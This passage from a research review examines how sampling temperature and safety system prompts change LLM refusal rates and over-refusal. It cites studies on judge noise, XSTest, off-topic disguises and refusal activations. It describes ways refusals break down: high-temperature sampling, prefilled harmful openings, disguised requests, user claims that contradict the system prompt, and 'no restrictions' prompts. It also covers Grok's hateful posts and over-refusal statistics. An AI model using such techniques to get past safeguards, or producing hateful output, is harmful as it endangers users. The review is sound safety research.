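The flip rate counts label changes in either direction, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean that a model refuses less often. It rises when the model answers a request it usually refuses, which is a lost refusal, but also when it refuses a request it usually answers. A reply can also move between a refusal and a hedged answer, or between a hedged answer and full compliance. In Larsen's analysis of Llama 3.1, 24.9% of requests changed label at least once over all 20 runs. When Larsen counted hedged answers as refusals, this fell to 11.4%, so more than half of the unstable requests moved only between refusals and hedged answers.

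Harmful output is a third quantity, because a reply can fail to refuse and still contain nothing dangerous, for instance if it treats a request for a threatening letter as a request for a polite complaint. A model can also produce harmful text in reply to a request that it had handled harmlessly before. Howard and colleagues measured how often this happened at T=2. Among requests that a model answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, between 0.72% (Qwen3.5) and 1.40% (Llama 3.1) of the sampled replies were harmful.

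High temperature therefore rarely makes a harmless answer dangerous. However, the measurement probably misses some harm because the researchers appear to have limited replies to 128 tokens (roughly 90 words), whereas Larsen allowed 512. A 128-token reply is long enough to recognise a refusal, but it may end before the dangerous part of a long set of instructions.

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found that instability can grow much faster than harm. Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory and speed up the model. They tested nine models at three levels of precision and six temperatures from 0 to 1, and had six other models judge about 322,000 replies. Among the models with weaker safety training, the share of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at T=1, even where the average rate of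 successful attacks changed only modestly.

A flip rate depends on how many times the researcher repeats each request, so that 53.0% does not necessarily mean that their models were less stable than Larsen's. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, the chance of seeing it both refuse and comply is 23% in five runs and 64% in twenty. Flip rates from two studies are comparable only if both studies used the same number of runs and the same labels.

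The study is most useful here for its design. Prasad and Pal tested every combination of precision and temperature except one, so they could check whether the two factors make each other worse. An experiment on system prompts needs the same kind of grid, with prompts in place of levels of precision. The combined damage was usually no greater than the sum of the separate effects. For seven of the nine models, the most compressed version was at least as safe as the original. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model at the start, whose rate of successful attacks rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

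Results from other studies at ordinary temperatures are mixed. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) describes Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing. In a calibration test of one model, with 100 samples of each request at each temperature, the failure rate rose from about 5.5% at T=0 to 6.8% at T=0.7 and 7.6% at T=1.

The rise of about two points may not reflect a steady loss of safety, because the definition of failure is broad. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), an earlier paper on the method, Broadwater counts any reply that the judge does not label safe and coherent as a failure. This includes gibberish and harmless non-refusals. The rise could therefore contain any mixture of garbled text, lost refusals and harm.

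The effect also depends on the model family. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased the average harmfulness score of Llama-based models but had no discernible effect on Mistral-based models.

### Noise in the measurements

A flip may come from the judge rather than the model. Larsen could partly separate the two because some of the five greedy replies to a request were identical, character for character. If the judge labels identical replies differently, the flip comes from the judge. Identical replies occurred for 73.4% of requests with Llama 3.1 and 17.6% with Qwen2.5.

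When all five replies to a request matched, the judge still gave them different labels on one of 643 requests for Llama 3.1 and 9 of 154 (5.8%) for Qwen2.5. At least 9 of Qwen2.5's 81 flips at T=0 were therefore judge errors. The true number is probably higher, since the check works only where all five replies match. Some of these errors may have occurred because Larsen left the judge at its default temperature of 1, so its labels were sampled at random.

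Two judges can also disagree in a consistent direction. Larsen had a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, label the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5. The judges gave the same label 89.1% of the time. When they disagreed, it was mostly because the Llama judge labeled a reply a refusal and Claude labeled it partial or full compliance. When Larsen kept only the replies on which both agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of the excluded flips may still have been real, because judges are most likely to disagree about borderline replies, and a model that switches between refusing and complying produces many of those.

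Label errors also affect the figures for lost refusals. Howard and colleagues selected each request because a single greedy reply to it was labeled a refusal. If that label was wrong, or the request was borderline, a later reply may get a different label even if the temperature had no effect. This could account for some of the 3.2% loss at T=1. Measuring the loss over repeated greedy runs would show how much.

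To estimate how many samples a reliable test needs, Larsen took Llama 3.1's most common label over five seeds as the correct one and measured how often fewer seeds gave the same label.

| Temperature | One seed | Three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| T=0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| T=0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| T=0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| T=1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

One run is almost enough to label a request correctly under greedy decoding, but at T=1 it gives the wrong label for about one request in ten. Larsen pooled all 20 runs from the four temperatures and needed three samples for 95% agreement and ten for 98%.

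These numbers are minimums. The smaller samples come from the same runs that define the correct label, so agreement automatically reaches 100% once the sample includes all of them. The most common label is also a lenient standard for safety. A request that the model refuses in three runs and answers in two counts as refused, although a user would need only a few attempts to get an answer. The table also stops at T=1, so a test at T=2 may need more runs.

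Howard and colleagues' results point to another source of noise. For Gemma-4-E4B on WildJailbreak at T=2, preservation varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points. If the 967 requests in that group had varied independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.1 points. Something therefore made many replies fail together under some seeds but not others.

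One possible explanation is that the software restarts the random number generator from the same seed for each request. Every reply then uses the same first random number, and an unlucky number can push many replies away from a refusal at once. The pattern doesn't occur in every model. For Gemma-4-E2B on the same test set, the standard deviation was only 0.6 points. But where it does occur, adding more requests does little to reduce the noise. The ten-seed average for Gemma-4-E4B still has a standard error of 1.6 points. An experimenter who ran each system prompt once, under different seeds, could easily mistake a five-point difference between seeds for an effect of the prompt.

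### Conditions that remain untested

Larsen supplied no system prompt and used each model's default chat template. Qwen2.5 was therefore tested with a minimal system prompt, the default sentence in its template, and Qwen3 with no system text. The two models also differ in training, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of that sentence.

Only Howard and colleagues went above T=1, and they turned reasoning off on the five models that offer it. A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before it replies, and the software samples those tokens at the same temperature. Reasoning could give the model time to recognise a harmful request and return to a refusal after an unlucky word, but a long chain of it could also do harm by giving the sampler many more chances to pick an unlikely token before the reply begins.

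Large commercial models are also mostly missing from these experiments. Broadwater's comparison of four models includes OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only up to T=0.8, and it takes fewer samples as the temperature rises: 100 per request at T=0, 50 at T=0.5 and 20 at T=0.8. Broadwater's reason is that failures are easier to find at higher temperatures. Average failure rates can still be compared across temperatures, but not the number of requests that fail at least once. A failure that occurs 2% of the time has an 87% chance of appearing in 100 samples and only a 33% chance in 20.

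Another gap is disguised requests. Larsen's requests were direct, as were the WildJailbreak requests that make up most of Howard and colleagues' test. A request wrapped in a story or a false excuse may leave the model with a smaller refusal margin. In the two-token model, refusals of such requests would be less reliable even at T=1, and a safety prompt that added the same amount to every margin would raise their refusal rate more than that of requests with larger margins.

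## Experiments that change the system prompt

Studies that vary the system prompt mostly don't vary the temperature. When they report one, it is between 0 and 1. They show what a safety prompt does at ordinary settings, including how many harmless requests it causes the model to refuse, but its effect at T=2 has to be inferred.

### Two safety prompts from 2023

Meta released Llama 2 with a recommended system prompt that stressed safety. Mistral AI released Mistral 7B without one and later added a "guardrail" prompt. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested both models with and without these prompts at T=0. They wrote 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 harmful counterparts, and labelled every reply by hand. The table gives the share of questions each model refused outright.

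| | Harmful questions | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no prompt | 23.5% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, guardrail prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no prompt | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, original prompt | 99.5% | 38.0% |

The guardrail prompt made a model that had answered most harmful questions refuse most of them, but its effect was uneven. With the prompt, Mistral 7B refused to justify discrimination against Romani or non-binary people but still justified it against disabled and trans people.

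The prompt barely helped Llama 2, which never fully answered a harmful question with or without it. The prompt also nearly tripled the model's outright refusals of harmless questions. With the prompt, the model would not engage with any question that mentioned Hitler, even though it could otherwise explain why he invaded Poland.

Meta stopped recommending the prompt after an early version of the study and other criticism. By contrast, when Röttger and colleagues showed Mistral AI its model's unsafe replies, the company offered the guardrail prompt as an alternative to the plain model, which it described as intentionally unmoderated.

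The results at T=0 seem to clearly support dropping the Llama 2 prompt, but the test could not detect one possible benefit. The prompt may also have raised refusal margins that were already positive, which would make refusals more consistent at high temperature without changing any greedy replies.

With Mistral, the guardrail prompt moved about two thirds of the harmful questions from a negative margin to a positive one. If many of the new margins were small, high-temperature sampling would undo much of the gain.

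### Better judgement or more refusals

More recent prompts have also increased refusals of both harmful and harmless questions. *PsychoSafe* (2026) tested a prompt meant to make a model give psychologically informed refusals. Without retraining, the prompt raised the model's refusals of XSTest's harmful questions from 59.0% to 78.5%, counting partial refusals. It raised refusals of the harmless questions from 13.2% to 24.0%.

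Such a prompt might have made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might only have made it readier to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. It uses the share of harmful requests refused, H, and the share of harmless requests refused, FA (for "false alarms"):

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

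The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means that refusals separate the two kinds of request better, and a lower criterion, c, means that the model refuses more readily overall.

For the *PsychoSafe* figures, d′ rises only from 1.34 to 1.50 while c falls from 0.44 to −0.04, so most of the change is a greater readiness to refuse. For Mistral 7B's outright refusals, d′ rises from about 1.7 to 2.5 and c falls from about 1.6 to 0.1, so the guardrail prompt also seems to have improved the model's discrimination. The 1.7 is imprecise because it depends on only two refusals of harmless questions. A prompt may improve discrimination more in a model that has had little safety training.

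Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this method on a much larger scale. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking about unclear ones. Each family came in three levels of detail:

- Vague prompts only name the priority, as in "Be safety-first when responding."
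- Explicit prompts say when it applies, for instance to requests for illegal or abusive actions.
- Explicit prompts with a fallback also say what to do in doubtful cases.

The researchers gave ten open-weight models 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests under every prompt. They gave three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, samples of about 30. They requested a temperature of 0 for the open-weight runs described in their appendix and 1 for Gemini, but did not specify one for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

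The prompts mainly changed the criterion. All 13 models refused more readily under the prompts that prioritised refusing than under those that prioritised answering. More detailed prompts also lowered the criterion but had no reliable effect on d′. The table shows the refusal rates these averages imply for a hypothetical model with a d′ of 2.37, about the average in the study.

| Prompts | Criterion | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
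|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first | 0.553 | 74% | 4.1% |
| Refusing first | 0.302 | 81% | 6.9% |
| Vague, all families | 0.506 | 75% | 4.5% |
| Explicit with fallback, all families | 0.363 | 79% | 6.1% |

The choice of model affected d′ far more than the choice of prompt. d′ ranged from 0.98 to 3.02 among the ten open-weight models, while the reported averages for prompt families ranged from 2.25 to 2.46. An operator whose assistant confuses harmful and harmless requests would therefore gain more from a better model than from a better prompt.

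The study probably understates how well a prompt like the pharmacy's can work, because it counts a reply as a refusal only if the reply offers no concrete alternative. A reply that declines and then offers something useful is classed as "safe help", which the calculation treats as a failure to refuse. The pharmacy's deployment-specific prompt tells the assistant to decline and offer a pharmacist, so the measured refusal rate could fall if the prompt worked perfectly.

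The labels are also uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B did the initial labelling from the replies alone, without the requests. A person labelled 105 replies from the commercial models. The automatic label matched 18 of the 21 replies this person labelled as refusals, but only 5 of the 27 labelled as safe help.

### What a shift in the criterion means at high temperature

Suppose that refusal margins follow a bell curve for harmful requests and another with the same spread for harmless requests. Under greedy decoding, the model refuses every request with a margin above zero. A prompt that adds the same amount D to every margin then lowers the criterion and leaves d′ unchanged, which is close to what Gupta and Tanwisuth observed.

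The figures above give a rough estimate of how much temperature a prompt could offset. The average harmful request has a margin of 0.63 standard deviations under an answering-first prompt, and switching to a refusing-first prompt adds 0.25. In the two-token model, returning to the T=1 refusal rate requires adding D=(T−1)m to the margin m, so an addition of 0.25 would offset a rise in temperature to about 1.4. At T=2, the prompt would have to add 0.63.

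The estimate could be too high, because an answering-first prompt may itself lower the margin. A refusing-first prompt would then add less over a minimal prompt than over an answering-first one. The researchers also ran the models without a system prompt, but left those runs out of their statistical tests. The estimate could also be too low, because a prompt that names the dangers of one service might add much more to the margin on the requests that matter there. The calculation also averages over 13 very different models, not all of which were tested at T=0.

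A uniform D also raises the margins of harmless requests. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) compared system prompts that ranged from putting helpfulness first to putting safety first. The prompts that emphasised safety increased over-refusal on three sets of harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

### Instructions for one service

A deployment-specific prompt is also meant to keep the assistant within its service. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) tested how well models stay within such limits. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a scheduler of medical appointments. Each prompt gave the assistant's role, what it should and should not answer, a standard reply to requests outside its scope, and examples. They ran the open-weight models at T=0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20, and left commercial models at their defaults.

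The off-topic requests began as 3,351 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The researchers first gave the assistants these questions unchanged, then had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model disguise each one as something the assistant might handle. One question was to write 8 and 2/4 as an improper fraction, and the disguised version presented the number as a customer's transaction to be classified for a compliance audit. The appointment scheduler refused the plain question but answered the disguised one.

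Each model's score is the harmonic mean of the share of legitimate requests it accepts and the share of off-topic requests it refuses, averaged over the plain and disguised versions. A model therefore cannot score well by refusing or answering everything.

Many models failed badly on the disguised questions. Llama 3.3 70B refused 69.7% of the plain questions but only 4.2% of the disguised ones. The strongest commercial models of 2025 did much better. Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 95% of both kinds.

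Lei and colleagues then tried what they call system-prompt grounding, in which the software adds a sentence to the end of the user's message and leaves the system prompt unchanged. The sentence begins with "Forget the above text and focus on the system prompt", followed by a request for an appropriate reply.

| Model | Legitimate requests accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
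|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| with the reminder | 98.3% | 98.4% | 85.4% | 95.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 84.6% | 81.9% | 24.0% | 65.1 |
| with the reminder | 86.2% | 99.8% | 96.8% | 91.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% | 63.9 |
| with the reminder | 37.1% | 97.4% | 69.3% | 51.2 |

The paper's abstract gives the gains as 41% for Llama and 27% for Qwen, but these are percentage points of the combined score. The relative increases were 76% for Llama and 41% for Qwen.

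The gains are large because the reminder makes both models refuse most of the disguised questions and almost no additional legitimate ones. With Gemma, the same reminder halves the share of legitimate requests it accepts, and its score falls. The effect also varies by language. In Chinese, the reminder cut the share of legitimate requests that Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model accepted from 75% to 30%. An operator could not safely reuse the reminder with another model or language without testing it again.

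The results also suggest that an instruction has more effect when it comes just before the reply. Operators could therefore try repeating a safety prompt's main point after the user's message, although this study did not test that with harmful requests.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse a request for a bomb recipe even without a system prompt, but nothing in its training discourages it from simplifying a fraction. A refusal to simplify one because it is off topic comes entirely from the operator's instructions, which have to overcome a strong tendency to answer. Refusals of off-topic requests may therefore have only a small margin over answering, and become less frequent at high temperature to a greater degree than refusals of harmful requests.

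### How much detail helps

Lei and colleagues also varied the length of the system prompt by splitting each prompt into eight parts and adding them one at a time. With only the first part, Llama 3.3 refused 18.4% of the plain off-topic questions. It refused 84.6% with six parts, but only 70.7% with all eight. Qwen3 30B's refusal rate rose from 29.8% to 86.2% with seven parts, then fell to 82.3% with all eight.

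Mistral accepted 90.6% of legitimate requests with one part of the prompt and 71.7% with all eight, a drop too large to call marginal, as the paper does. Since each part has different content, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the prompt's length from the effect of its content.

In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added between 1 and 20 simple rules to the system prompt of an adventure game, each requiring certain text under a certain condition, and then sent messages that triggered the rules. The five commercial and open-weight models they tested, all from early 2025 or before, followed the rules reasonably well when there were only a few, but their success rate approached zero as the number of rules approached 20. This happened even though no message tried to trick the model or contradicted a rule. The main text doesn't give the sampling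 temperature.

The prompts that Mu and colleagues took from two public collections of assistants contained 5.1 rules on average. This average excludes prompts with no identifiable rules, so the typical assistant probably has fewer. The pharmacy's short prompt already has about six: decline three kinds of dangerous request, decline unrelated requests, open with fixed words and offer a pharmacist.

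Long prompts can still help. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studied unwanted habits that models pick up from their training data, and repeated some of its tests with the detailed system prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude. The habits became much rarer with these prompts but did not disappear. These habits are not failures to refuse harmful requests, but the result suggests that a model can use a long description of how it should behave, even if it would fail a test that requires following 20 separate rules exactly.

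The level of detail in a system prompt is known to affect how readily a model refuses harmful requests, but it has not been shown to affect the model's judgement about them. None of these studies compares a generic safety prompt with a deployment-specific one on the same harmful requests.

### Instructions that compete

The system prompt is only part of what the model reads. A user may contradict it, for example by claiming to be a pharmacist who needs to know a lethal dose. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, but they cannot guarantee that a model always will.

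Mu and colleagues used 14 prompts based on real assistants to test conflicts between the system prompt and the user's request. In one case, the system prompt limited the assistant to sales emails, and the user asked for an email to Apple's chief executive about cancelling a subscription. GPT-4o declined and explained its purpose as an assistant, but Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email.

The researchers also filled the conversation with examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, before testing whether the model still followed its instructions. The model failed to follow them more often as the researchers spread more examples over separate turns. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did much better than GPT-4o on this test, but its improvement over GPT-4o was smaller on tests where the user directly contradicted the rules.

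A model's own mistakes can also make it refuse less often. Lei and colleagues tested models acting as a human resources assistant. They started conversations with a disguised off-topic question that the model was known to accept, then asked a plain off-topic one. Llama 3.3 refused 99.6% of the plain questions at the start of a conversation, but only 53.0% after one such mistake. Qwen3 30B's refusal rate fell from 99.9% to 80.6%, while that of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model barely changed on the plain questions.

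At high temperature, the assistant may by chance answer a request that it would normally refuse. That answer stays in the conversation and may weaken later refusals. The temperature experiments used single requests, so they would have missed this effect. A safety prompt might limit it because the prompt also stays in the conversation, but in this test the assistant's detailed instructions did not prevent the drop in refusals.

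### Grok in July 2025

System prompts can also weaken a model's restraint, as xAI found with its chatbot Grok. In July 2025, Grok's account on the social network X posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. In a statement on 12 July, xAI blamed outdated instructions, which an update to the software around the model had added for about 16 hours. The company said the language model itself had not changed.

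xAI said that it had tested the instructions to find the lines responsible. These told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, as a human would. Nothing in them asked for hateful content. The company concluded that they had led Grok to match the tone of hateful posts when it should have declined to respond.

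An uncontrolled incident like this can show that a failure is possible in a real service. If xAI's account is correct, a few lines about style were enough to override much of the model's training. But the incident can't show how large the effect was or which line caused most of it. The messages Grok received also changed during those hours, because users tried to provoke it once the first posts attracted attention. xAI's own tests could in principle separate these causes, but xAI gave no figures from them in its statement and did not mention the temperature.

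The case is still relevant to operators who run models at high temperature, because those who want varied text often want a lively persona too. An instruction to be provocative may lower refusal margins while the high temperature makes small margins riskier. Before adding a safety prompt, these operators should check whether their existing instructions are part of the problem.

### Whether the trade is worth it

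A safety prompt has strong practical advantages. It needs only a few sentences, takes effect immediately and doesn't require access to the model's parameters. The operator can also name dangers that general safety training may underemphasize, such as ways to obtain a medicine without a prescription, and can remove the prompt if it causes problems. By contrast, Mu and colleagues had to collect thousands of examples and retrain Llama 3.1 8B to make it follow system prompts more reliably.

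How much over-refusal matters depends on how many harmful requests the service receives. Suppose the pharmacy gets 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and 5% of the harmless ones sound dangerous. If a safety prompt changes refusal rates as much as switching from answering-first to refusing-first prompts does in the table above, the assistant refuses seven or eight more harmful requests. It also turns away about 14 more customers with legitimate questions, assuming the prompt has no effect on messages that sound innocent. This is probably a good trade for a service that could enable serious harm, but it could be a poor one for a fiction-writing tool, where far more of the harmless requests mention violence.

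Röttger and colleagues found that minimal changes to a system prompt or a question could turn a refusal into an answer, or the reverse, even at T=0. A result for one safety prompt may therefore not hold for a close paraphrase. Gupta and Tanwisuth used three versions of each prompt, which makes their averages more reliable, but they pooled the versions, so their results don't show how much the best and worst differed. An operator who deploys a single version needs to test that exact text, with harmful and harmless requests, at the temperature the service will use.

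## Evidence from inside the model

The experiments on system prompts suggest that a safety prompt mainly makes a model more likely to refuse. Researchers can also examine the model's internal computations to help determine whether a safety prompt affects the same step that temperature disturbs.

### Before the first word

A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block updates the activation using information from earlier tokens. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 blocks and 3,584 numbers per activation. After the last block, the model uses the activation of the final prompt token to score candidates for the first word of the reply.

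The software divides the logits by the temperature T only after the model has computed them, so the prompt's activations are the same at T=2 as under greedy decoding. Temperature can change later activations only by changing which tokens the sampler adds to the text.

Howard and colleagues tested how well a model's activations on the prompt predict whether it will refuse. For each of their seven models, they fitted a readout, a simple formula that estimates the probability of refusal under greedy decoding from the activation of the last prompt token. They fitted it on 1,000 requests and tested it on 500 others. Given one request that the model refused and one that it did not, the readout scored the refused one higher more than 99% of the time (AUROC 0.992 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance).

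These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers used the same 500 requests to choose which layer to read. Half of the requests were plainly harmful and half were harmless, so a readout that detected only harmful subject matter would also have scored well. In a related test on Qwen2.5, a readout of ten categories of harm reached an average AUROC of 0.937 at its best block, but it already reached 0.903 at block 0, the first block. Much of what a readout detects may therefore be vocabulary.

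The researchers then used the logit lens to see at which block the words of a refusal emerge. This tool converts an activation from an intermediate block into token scores as if it had come from the last block. In 17 refusals that began "I'm sorry, but I", they looked at the position where the model was about to produce "sorry". The word was the top prediction in none of the 17 at block 18, in 14 at block 22, and in all 17 by block 23.

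Howard and colleagues conclude that the refusal precedes its wording. This is true across tokens, since the readout works before the model has produced any of the reply. It is less clear across layers, because the readout for Qwen2.5 also worked best at layer 22. The researchers warn that the logit lens does not show where the model decides to refuse.

Even so, a safety prompt can do only a limited amount because it acts before the model's words are sampled. At high temperature, the model still processes a harmful request as it normally would, but the choice of the first words becomes less reliable. A system prompt changes the processing before that choice, so it can help by widening the refusal margin or by making later words more likely to return to a refusal after a bad start.

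### After the opening is lost

Howard and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what sampling changes. These are separate networks trained to break an activation down into a few recognisable patterns, called features. For Qwen2.5, the autoencoders use about 64 features per token from a dictionary of 131,072. The researchers looked for features that were more active on requests the model refused, and paired each with a control feature that was active about as often but had little connection to refusal. They then tracked two refusal features over the first four tokens of sampled replies to harmful requests.

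| Share of the first four tokens where the feature is active | T=1 | T=2 | T=3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature in block 19 | 32.7% | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| Feature in block 27 | 48.7% | 41.4% | 35.5% |

Across the wider set of features, the median refusal feature lost 3.9 percentage points between T=1 and T=2, while the median control feature gained 0.3.

This decline must come from replies with different words, because the same prompt followed by the same words gives the same activations at any temperature. At T=2, 57% of the samples repeated the first four tokens of the greedy reply, and their activations matched the greedy ones. Another 19% opened with a different known refusal phrase, and in these the block 27 feature was active at 26.3% of positions, compared with 56.1% in the samples that repeated the greedy opening. The feature therefore partly tracks the usual wording of a refusal, so a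 drop in its activity does not prove that the model is closer to complying.

The remaining 24% of samples did not begin with any known refusal phrase. Many must still have been refusals, because Qwen2.5 lost only about 7% of its refusals on the same benchmark at T=2. A rough way to describe the loss is

$$\text{loss} = s \times f$$

where s is the share of samples without a refusing opening and f is the share of those that never refuse. With s at 24% and a loss of 7%, f is about 28%. (The two measurements used slightly different requests and samples, and the formula assumes that no reply with a refusing opening goes on to comply.) A safety prompt that widened the margin would lower s, and one that steered later words back to refusal would lower f. Halving either would halve the loss.

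### Why a model may not recover

There is a reason to expect f to be high when the reply begins by complying. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base versions, which had not had this training. They gave both versions harmful requests along with harmful answers, and measured at each position how far their predictions for the next token differed. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

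$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the trained model's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the base model's. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer, which suggests that once a harmful answer is under way, the trained model continues it much as the base model would.

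The researchers also changed the opening words of replies directly. The base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers made its replies begin "I apologize, but I cannot", that fell to 2.1%. For Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. They then started the safety-trained models' replies with the first words of a harmful answer. The share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more words.

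Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example replies rarely begin to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, where the model is scored on its own replies, it almost always refuses such requests from the start, so it gets little practice at recovering from a bad start. When the researchers trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, it became more resistant to several attacks, including repeated random sampling, which supports their explanation.

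However, the forced openings are a harsher test than high temperature because they came from actual harmful answers. A sampled reply that loses its usual opening may instead start with a warning or a comment on the law, which leads naturally to a refusal. This could explain why Qwen2.5 recovers so often. The two models in the study are also old. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but it presents a model trained to write an assessment of the request before deciding whether to answer. In that model, the effect of training extends across the whole assessment and peaks near the decision.

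Refusals that come late in a reply seem fragile. Of 8,512 greedy refusals, Howard and colleagues found only 31 that opened as if to comply, typically with an offer to help, and then declined. When they sampled 310 replies to those 31 requests at T=2, 104 (about a third) were coherent non-refusals, compared with an average loss of 8% for all refusals.

An operator could ask for late refusals directly by writing, "If you have started to answer a harmful request, stop and decline." None of these studies tested such an instruction.

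### How safety prompts move activations

The evidence is better for the first route, a wider margin. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) investigated whether safety prompts help models recognise harmful requests or only make them refuse more. They wrote 100 pairs of questions that share a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. They ran these on eight 7-billion-parameter chat models, with no safety prompt and with each of three generic safety prompts, and recorded the activation of the last prompt token after the final block.

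To visualise the activations, they reduced each one to the two dimensions along which the whole set varied most. Harmful and harmless questions formed largely separate groups without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably separate them further. The prompts moved both groups in similar directions, usually towards the region where the models refused more often. The movement towards refusal was clearest for harmful questions.

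The researchers also sampled 20 replies to each question. The table shows results for four of the models with no safety prompt and with Meta's original prompt for Llama 2.

| | Harmful questions with a complying reply: no prompt | With prompt | Harmless questions with a refusal: no prompt | With prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67% | 12% | 0% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 65% | 20% | 0% | 5% |
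| Vicuna 1.5 | 21% | 5% | 1% | 8% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 21% |

For OpenChat and Mistral, the prompt prevented far more harmful replies than it caused mistaken refusals, even though it moved the activations for both harmful and harmless questions. Most of the harmless questions were easy, so their activations probably started far from the boundary and could move some way towards it without crossing it.

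Zheng and colleagues chose the activation that determines the first word, so their result connects directly to the refusal margin. The model computes the score of token $i$ by multiplying the final activation, $h$, number by number with a fixed list of weights for that token, $u_i$, and adding up the products. The amount that a safety prompt adds to the margin between "Sorry" and "Sure" is therefore

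$$D = (u_{\text{Sorry}} - u_{\text{Sure}}) \cdot (h_{\text{safety}} - h_{\text{minimal}})$$

A prompt can move the activation far without adding to this margin if the movement is in an unrelated direction. The researchers fitted the study's refusal direction to the refusal rates of whole replies, so it is not exactly the one in this formula. A shift along the fitted direction makes a positive D likely but doesn't show how large D is.

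Later findings are mostly consistent with this. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble* (2025) found that safety reminders in the system prompt made models more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests, but did not necessarily widen the gap between the two. Defences that rewrote the user's request did widen it. The change in criterion that Gupta and Tanwisuth measured fits the result for safety reminders, though they note that refusals are only an indirect measure of whether a model recognises harm.

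### Do safety prompts reach deep enough?

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, give a less favourable account. They ran 100 general-purpose queries through 17 models with 20 system prompts and compared the activations at each layer with those from a run without a system prompt. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), equals 1 when the activations for a query's tokens relate to each other in the same way in both runs. They counted a layer as changed if its average CKA fell below 0.95.

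In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona changed 50.3% of layers on average. Safety prompts changed only 7.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 4.9% for minimal prompts. Yet a readout identified the category of prompt with an average accuracy of 97.8%. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions but do not act on them deeply, and suggest this is why such instructions are easy to circumvent.

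The measurements are compatible with Zheng's. CKA subtracts the average activation of a query's tokens before it compares two runs, so if a safety prompt added the same shift to every token, CKA would still equal 1, even if the shift changed the first word of the reply. A readout would easily detect such a shift. The two papers could be describing the same effect, which CKA is poorly suited to measure.

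The queries also gave the model little to refuse, since they covered facts, reasoning and creative writing rather than harmful requests. Usama and Chang found that safety prompts and "You have no restrictions" changed the same layers to a similar degree, but the two instructions could still push the refusal margin in opposite directions, because CKA measures how much a layer changes and ignores the direction.

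In the study, prompts that restricted the model to a subject area changed 26.2% of layers, far more than the short safety prompts did, although this varied widely between models. The pharmacy's prompt combines such a restriction with safety instructions, so it may change more of the computation than a generic safety prompt. It is unknown whether that would make the model's refusals steadier at high temperature.

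### Which links are causal

Most of these results are correlations. A readout can predict refusal from information that the model never uses, and a feature can be active during refusals without producing them. To show a cause, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the reply changes.

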